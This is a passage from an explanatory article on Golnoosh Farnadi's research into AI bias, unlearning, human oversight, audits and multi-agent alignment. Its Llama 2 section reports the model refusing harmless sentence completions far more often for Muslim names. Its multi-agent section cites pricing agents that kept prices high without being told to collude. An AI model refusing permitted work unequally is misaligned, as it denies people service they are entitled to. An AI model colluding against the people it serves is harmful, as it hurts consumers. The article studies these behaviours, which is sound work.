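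The abstentions matter most for the claim because a prompt might make the model abstain without removing its bias. In those cases the probe only has to predict "abstention", which doesn't show whether the model still encodes a stereotype. A better test would train a probe to identify the stereotyped option when the model abstains, then alter the part of the hidden state that the probe uses and see whether the answers change. The bias may well still be there, but this experiment can't distinguish removing the bias from suppressing it.

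### What the reasoning chains contain

Three researchers labelled 257 reasoning chains by hand for seven behaviours, such as explicit bias, admitting that information is missing, and exploiting the wording of the question. They trained a classifier for each behaviour and ran the classifiers on another 27,308 chains. Agreement between the labellers averaged 0.63, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It was below 0.5 for two of the behaviours, and the classifiers for those two missed the researchers' accuracy target. The hand-labelled sample contained no chains from Mistral, so the Mistral results depend on classifiers trained on other models' chains.

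Reasoning chains that led to biased answers were about as logical as those that led to abstention. The only behaviour associated with abstaining was acknowledging that the question lacked information. Some biased answers came from chains that invented details or rejected an option because of its grammar, and others did not follow from the reasoning.

When asked whether men or women are more likely to be homeless, the model answered "men", citing men's overrepresentation among homeless people. The researchers used this response to illustrate correct reasoning, but the answer counts as wrong on the benchmark. The abstention rate therefore measures caution as well as prejudice, and a model that always abstained would get a perfect score. BBQ also includes questions whose context gives the answer, which can identify such a model, but the main results cover only the unanswerable ones.

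Explicitly biased statements and appeals to outside authority appeared only on SocioEconomicQA. Pearman and colleagues suspect that the models had seen the three older benchmarks in training and had learned to abstain on them. There is some direct evidence that the models had seen BBQ, because their reasoning chains about its unanswerable questions repeated text from the answerable ones word for word. But the type of question may also matter, since SocioEconomicQA asks about women and men in general, which invites statistics, while a BBQ question about two strangers does not.

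The researchers also capped every chain of reasoning at 200 tokens. They illustrate an answer that doesn't follow from its reasoning with a chain that stops before reaching a conclusion. They attribute QwQ's poor results to "overthinking", but QwQ is a reasoning model, and the cap may have cut it off before it finished.

### When declining to answer is the harm

Abstaining is the right answer in these benchmarks, but refusing can also be a form of unequal treatment. Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues studied this in Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, in *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024). Meta had reported that the model's chat versions produced no toxic text on ToxiGen, a benchmark of hateful statements. The researchers took stereotypes from ToxiGen and wrote harmless sentences for the model to complete, changing only the name.

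For instance, a Llama 2 model completed a sentence about John getting into a plane by sending him to Hawaii. When the name was Mohammed, it refused because it should not refer to "harmful or violent acts". The researchers ran 1,792 prompts three times on each of four models, including one from the older Llama 1, and labelled all 21,504 outputs by hand. These are the refusal rates for the three sizes of Llama 2:

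| Names | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim | 22% | 27% | 40% |
| White American | 2% | 4% | 26% |

These figures exclude refusals whose explanation was itself harmful, which the researchers counted separately. An automatic toxicity classifier scored every output zero because the refusals were polite. The bias became visible only when people compared answers for different names. Names are an imperfect stand-in for groups, and refusal rates varied even between names from the same group.

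### Training for balance

If prompts and refusals leave the associations in place, the alternative is to change the weights. Arzaghi, Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, did this with a method adapted from unlearning, which retrains a model to remove something it has learned. Their training objective has four parts:

−λ<sub>1</sub> · (loss on the stereotyped answer) + λ<sub>2</sub> · (loss on the other answer) + λ<sub>3</sub> · (difference between their probabilities)² + λ<sub>4</sub> · (change from the original model on neutral text).

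The first part has a minus sign, so it makes the stereotyped answer less likely, while the second makes the opposite answer more likely. On their own, these two could overshoot and reverse the bias, so the third penalises any gap in either direction. The fourth protects the model's general use of language.

Retrained versions of Llama, Gemma and Phi showed less gender bias on three benchmarks, including SocioEconomicQA. When the researchers used these models for decisions about credit, employment and income, fairness between women and men improved in most settings, without a significant loss of accuracy. Adding other corrections to the decision task, such as training examples with the genders swapped, helped further.

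This is stronger evidence of a useful change than a benchmark score alone, because the retraining didn't use the decision tasks. But this method counts a model as fair if it gives "women" and "men" equal probability, while the chain-of-thought study counts it as fair if it declines to choose. A model that picked one of the two at random would have no average bias by the first standard, but it would never abstain, as the second standard requires it to. The retraining method also treats gender as binary.

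### Unlearning in one language

Unlearning can also remove private facts, for example when someone asks a company to delete their data. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) asked whether a fact removed in one language also disappears in others. They taught Aya-Expanse 8B, an open multilingual model, facts about 200 fictional authors in ten languages. They then made it unlearn two of the authors in one language at a time, by training it to do worse on questions about those two while still doing well on the rest.

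The table shows the probability the model gave to correct answers about the two authors, adjusted for answer length. The last column is for a comparison model that was never taught about them.

| Language of the question | Before | After unlearning in English | Never taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| French | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Russian | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Hindi | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.31 |

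A company that checked only in English would think the facts were gone, but someone could still retrieve them in Hindi. A gentler unlearning method did less damage to the model's knowledge of the other authors, but its effect spread even less to other languages and left the French figure at 0.68. Unlearning tended to carry over more between languages with similar grammar, though the correlation was modest (0.35 to 0.40). *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports a related pattern in other models, with more transfer between languages that share a script or family.

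When the researchers trained the model in English to answer "Unknown" to questions about national stereotypes, stereotyped answers fell substantially in all the languages tested. This doesn't fit the paper's general conclusion that unlearning stays mostly within one language. The model may have learned a habit of choosing "Unknown", and that habit may transfer between languages more easily than the loss of a specific fact. Consistent with this, the researchers found that without a safeguard in the training, the model gave neutral answers even to unrelated questions.

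### The same question in other words

The results of all these tests depend on how the researchers phrase the questions. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) measured how much phrasing and layout matter for factual questions, using 16 models and eight benchmarks. They use the term prompt multiplicity for the problem that different versions of a prompt give similar overall accuracy but different answers to individual questions. Suppose a model taking a two-question test gets only the first question right with one version of the prompt and only the second right with another. Its accuracy is 50% both times, even though both answers changed.

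The researchers shuffled the order of the answer options in Med-HALT, a medical benchmark. Llama2-13B-Chat's accuracy stayed near 35%, varying by less than half a percentage point, but the model changed its answer on 61% of the questions. Llama3-8B-Instruct was equally accurate and changed its answer on 31%. A question counts as changed if the model answers differently for even one ordering, so testing more orderings can raise this share but not lower it.

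A user can catch an unstable error by asking again, but a model that repeats the same mistake needs better data or an outside check. Ganesh and colleagues tested methods for detecting false statements and found that they mostly picked out unstable answers, whether or not they were correct. Giving the models relevant documents reduced errors overall but added a source of instability, because rewording a question could bring up different documents.

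In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) applied this concern to bias testing by rewriting BBQ questions in controlled ways, for example with synonyms, in a formal style or in African American English. They tested nine models and found that the effects differed by type of rewriting, so a benchmark written in one style can miss problems that affect people who write in another. People reviewed 4,452 of the automatic paraphrases and found their quality inconsistent, so the rewriting also needs to be checked.

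### How far the results apply to newer models

The models in the chain-of-thought study had between 7 and 32 billion weights, and the largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion, so their percentages are not estimates for the strongest models of late 2026. Qwen-32B abstained on nearly every BBQ question, which leaves little room to measure improvement in a stronger model. On StereoSet, though, larger size didn't help, and Qwen-32B abstained slightly less often than Qwen-7B.

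The chain-of-thought results are especially hard to extend to leading models, which now routinely reason at length, because the closest equivalent in the study, QwQ, had only 200 tokens. Outsiders also can't repeat the attention and probe analyses on models whose developers keep the weights private. They can still change a name, a language or the phrasing of a question and compare the answers, so these tests are the easiest of the group's methods to apply to other models.

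Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that a general-purpose model can't be fair in every setting, because different uses and populations call for different kinds of fairness. They recommend testing models in the specific contexts where people use them. For a hiring tool, that would mean checking whom it recommends. Even a perfect score on questions about two strangers at an event wouldn't show whether those recommendations are fair.

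## What does she say about how AI should be used and governed?

AI tools, such as those used in hiring, make recommendations, and people decide what to do with them. Most of Farnadi's public statements are about how those people should use AI and what rules governments should set for them.

### Interviews in 2021 and 2023

In November 2021, Farnadi told Davidson that any application that uses AI to make decisions needs a "human in the loop", someone who knows what biases the system may have and can overturn unfair decisions. For example, she said AI alone shouldn't decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. She also hoped for more regulation. Many companies won't share their data or algorithms because a researcher might find discrimination in them. She said one solution would be auditors who work with the company to detect and reduce discrimination.

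In 2023 she told Mila that models should serve only as "a helper or observer" and shouldn't make decisions without supervision. Correcting a model's bias doesn't guarantee fair decisions, because the people who use it may trust it blindly. She also criticised chatbots for giving no sources and for giving different users different information, so users can't know whether they are being discriminated against. That criticism is partly out of date, since many chatbots can now search the web and link to what they find.

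She wanted work on bias to focus on areas where anti-discrimination law already exists. This gives researchers a standard that courts can enforce, but it can miss other kinds of unequal treatment. For example, Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) reports that language models can associate different English dialects with different stereotypes. Anti-discrimination laws rarely name dialect, although it is often linked to race or national origin.

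Her *Interviews & Media* page lists nothing after 2023, so these statements may not match her current views in every detail. She makes her later arguments in two position papers with colleagues, from 2024 and 2025.

### Can a person catch the machine's mistakes?

Farnadi herself identified the main weakness of human oversight, which is that people like to trust. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues measured this by asking 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. In fact, the researchers had chosen the suggestions, and 12 of the 40 in the main test were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

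Ben Green reviewed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. A nominal human check can also make a faulty system look acceptable. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that its staff can oversee it. The public could then review the agency's justification.

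Discrimination is even harder to catch than a misread image because it may be visible only across many cases. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 10% of qualified women and 5% of qualified men. A recruiter who reads one file at a time cannot see the difference. An auditor would need to know who was qualified, and would need about 430 qualified people of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Llama 2's refusals, which looked harmless one at a time, posed the same problem.

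Some researchers want models to indicate when their output needs checking. According to McGill University's *McGill researchers develop a more efficient way to identify when AI responses* (2026), Mame Diarra Touré and David Stephens, who are not in Farnadi's group, found a more efficient way to build networks that estimate their own uncertainty. In one experiment, their method needed about 33 times fewer parameters than a common alternative. But a model can be confident even when its output is biased, and a reviewer who checks only uncertain cases would miss those errors.

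A human in the loop is therefore a weak safeguard if the person only approves or rejects the machine's answer. It would be stronger if reviewers recorded their own judgment before seeing the machine's, and had the time and authority to disagree. The organisation could insert known errors to measure how many the reviewers catch, and someone else would run an audit comparing outcomes across groups. Farnadi also asked for an audit.

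### Who should audit, and what Canadian law requires

Auditors who work with a company, as Farnadi proposed in 2021, can get data that outsiders can't. But a company that chooses and pays its auditor may pick a lenient one or keep the results to itself. *Missing Links in AI Governance*, a book she helped to edit, includes the case for more independence. UNESCO and Mila published it in March 2023, and its first chapter, by Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Sasha Costanza-Chock and Joy Buolamwini, is about credible third-party audits, according to the contents list in AIhub's *Missing links in AI governance* (2023).

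Farnadi was one of six editors of the collection published in French as *Angles morts de la gouvernance de l'IA*. The editors chose its 18 chapters after a worldwide call in 2021 for work on what people overlook about AI (Prud'homme, Régis and colleagues, 2023). The subjects include Indigenous peoples' rights, the place of poorer countries in AI governance, and autonomous weapons. Farnadi, Amanda Leal and Rebecca Salganik wrote the chapter on fairness and ethics in the AI industry. Mila (2023) noted at the launch that the Quebec government paid for part of the project.

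Farnadi was also a listed speaker for a workshop on the book. The workshop proposal, Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2022 WS #404 Missing Links in AI Governance* (2022), describes fairness in AI as a mathematical concept that nobody can define without the local context. An auditor faces the same problem, because a tool that passes a test in one country may fail it in another.

Independent audits can find problems. In *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported on an independent study of hiring algorithms, the kind of tool that first made Farnadi change her subject. But in *Auditer l’IA*, a review of a new book on auditing, Guillaud (2026) warns that audits have become the main means of regulating AI everywhere, and that they could become the only one and grow less effective as their use spreads.

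Canadian rules go only part of the way towards what she asked for:

- The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have let a minister order a company to undergo an audit if there were reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended.
- A federal directive makes government departments assess the impact of their automated decision systems and test the data for bias. It doesn't cover private companies.
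- Since September 2023, Quebec's privacy law has given people the right to know when a decision about them was fully automated, and to put their case to an employee who can review it. A company may be able to avoid this duty by having an employee approve each decision, however quickly.
- Ontario employers with 25 or more staff have had to disclose their use of AI in job postings since 1 January 2026, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Job interview bots?*.
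- Federal hiring managers remain accountable for decisions they make with AI and should check its output for bias, under Public Service Commission guidance described in The Filipino Post's *AI no solution for immigrant job seekers, study finds*.

None of these measures makes a private company submit to a regular, independent audit for discrimination.

General-purpose models also pose a technical problem for auditors because their answers change with the prompt, so testing one prompt covers very little of a model's behaviour. Farnadi and Elliot Creager of the University of Waterloo won a 2024 Catalyst grant to study this, through a program that funds joint projects between Canada CIFAR AI Chairs and other researchers. CIFAR says the project examines how prompts personalise a model's behaviour and how an auditor could cover all the behaviours of a single model. This work would address her 2023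 complaint that users can't compare their answers with other people's.

### The argument about cascading disparity

Farnadi, Havaei and Rostamzadeh (2024), in *Position*, subtitled *Cracking the Code of Cascading Disparity Towards Marginalized Communities*, try to explain why large models fail the same groups in so many ways. They write about foundation models, which developers train on very broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The argument has five steps:

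1. Data about marginalised communities are scarce. They also follow different patterns from the majority's, and vary within each community in complex ways.
2. Ordinary training gives every example about the same weight, so the majority dominates. If 90% of examples come from group X and 10% from Y, reducing X's loss by 0.1 lowers the average by 0.09. Reducing Y's loss by 0.5 lowers it by only 0.05.
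3. The model therefore learns a "flattened" internal representation of the smaller group, which leaves out distinctions that matter to it. It may give two different concepts from a minority culture the same representation.
4. Other failures follow. The model performs worse for the group and invents more facts about it. It also memorises individual examples instead of learning general patterns, which exposes people's private data. Its answers become more arbitrary and harder to explain, and its safety filters may miss slurs against the group.
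5. Many products use the same few models, so one flaw spreads widely. The models' output then enters the training data of later models, where the group may almost disappear.

If the problem lies in how a model represents different groups, a better prompt can't fix it, because prompting doesn't change the model's weights. Farnadi and her co-authors propose four changes to training and data collection. Developers should group similar data during training so that the majority's updates don't overwhelm the minority's, and measure the quality of each group's representation directly. They should also use mixture-of-experts models, which send different inputs to different parts of the network, and choose what new data to collect based on where the model is weak.

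The strongest objection is to the step from 3 to 4. The paper contains no experiments, and scarce data could separately cause poor representations, privacy leaks and invented facts. If so, repairing the representations wouldn't stop the leaks or the invented facts. Farnadi and her co-authors acknowledge that studies disagree about whether bias inside a model predicts bias in its uses. Researchers could test the step by improving a group's representation without adding data, then checking whether leaks and invented facts decrease.

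The remedies could also conflict. Giving a small group more of a network's capacity might improve the group's representation, but it might also help the network memorise data about the group's few members. Developers also have to identify the groups first, which raises the privacy problem that Farnadi's team tried to solve with encrypted fairness checks. The paper acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish data from marginalised communities from data that are simply poor.

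### Are larger models worse for minorities?

Farnadi told Mila in 2023 that "we have to break the trend of bigger and bigger models" because they create a monopoly structure and work for one community in particular. The 2024 paper is more cautious on the second point. It says that a larger model could in theory learn more of the differences between groups, but that the cost would be unsustainable.

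There is good evidence that making a model larger can help. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2020), Conneau and colleagues trained models on up to 100 languages. When they kept the model the same size, adding languages at first helped those with little data, but beyond a certain point it reduced performance overall. The languages had to share the network's limited capacity, and a larger network eased the problem.

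The pruning studies also support this. Farnadi and her co-authors cite such research as a sign that models are larger than the majority needs. But Tran and colleagues found that removing weights did the most damage to small groups, which suggests that the minority benefits from this extra capacity. The evidence is indirect, since shrinking a trained model is different from training a small one from the start.

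Larger models aren't reliably less prejudiced, however. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann and colleagues tested how models judge speakers of African American English. Larger models processed the dialect better and expressed less open prejudice against Black people, but they showed stronger negative stereotypes about people who wrote in it. In the Llama 2 tests, the largest model had the smallest gap in refusal rates between Muslim and white American names, but the highest refusal rates for both.

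Larger models often understand under-represented languages and dialects better, but may still treat their speakers unfairly. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general claim that larger models serve minorities worse.

The monopoly argument doesn't depend on those results. Training a leading model takes data and hardware that few organisations can afford, and companies that build products on one provider's model may find it hard to switch. Models with downloadable weights reduce this dependence because a community can adapt one to its own language, but the original developer still chooses most of the training data. The 2024 paper lists Google Research as the affiliation of all three authors, so its criticism of concentrated power comes from within one of the companies that hold that power.

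### When AI agents act for different people

*The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, a 2025 position paper, deals with several AI agents that work together or compete. Florian Carichon, Aditi Khandelwal and Marylou Fauchard are joint first authors, and Farnadi is the last author. They imagine the aftermath of an earthquake, when agents for a charity, two national governments and a delivery company must agree on how to distribute medical aid. The charity wants to send it where the need is greatest, each government prefers its own citizens, and the company wants to keep costs down.

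The paper distinguishes three meanings of "alignment" here. The agents have to coordinate on the task, follow the preferences of the people they represent, and respect human values such as protecting life. Researchers usually study the first separately from the other two. Carichon and colleagues argue that this is a mistake, because success at one can cause failure at another. For example, the four agents might quickly agree on a plan that suits all their clients but leaves a remote town without aid.

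They then draw on research showing that people in groups tend to defer to whoever seems confident, conform at the expense of good decisions, and feel less responsible when others share the task. If AI agents behave similarly, a developer could test each one alone, find nothing wrong, and still get a harmful group. The most direct evidence they cite is a 2024 experiment by Fish and colleagues, in which pricing agents built on language models kept prices above the competitive level without being told to collude.

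Carichon and colleagues recommend that researchers study the different kinds of alignment as one problem and build simulations and measures for groups of agents. They also recommend that researchers and regulators develop rules, such as contracts and penalties, for tracing who is responsible for what the agents do.

The main objection is that findings about people may not apply to software. A person conforms partly from fear of exclusion, and an AI agent may have no equivalent. But agents that run on the same model might agree more readily than people do, because they share the same errors. The paper's appendix says the social mechanisms may not transfer directly and calls them hypotheses to test. This is hard to reconcile with the main text's claim that the analysis shows new risks are inevitable. The pricing experiment shows that one such risk is real, but most of the others still need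 experiments with AI agents. *Loose Lips*, the study of privacy leaks between two agents, begins to provide them.

The proposed goal also leaves open how to choose fairly when no plan satisfies everyone. In that case, Carichon and colleagues recommend considering Pareto-optimal plans, in which no party can do better without another doing worse. Suppose two towns need ten medical kits each and only ten are available. Sending all ten to one town is Pareto-optimal, and so is sending five to each. The researchers call for clear measures to choose among such plans but don't specify any. One candidate would be the maxmin rule from the kidney exchange work, under which each town would get five kits.

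A second Catalyst grant, from 2025, paid for part of this work. Farnadi shares it with Amir-Hossein Karimi and Igor Grossmann of the University of Waterloo. Grants in that round were worth up to $50,000 a year for up to two years. Brooks and Sposini (2025) describe the project as combining machine learning with psychology and ethics to adapt AI to people's values and cultures, and to manage cooperation between AI systems. The two aims can conflict, as in the earthquake example, where an agent that follows its own government's preferences perfectly would put that country's citizens first.
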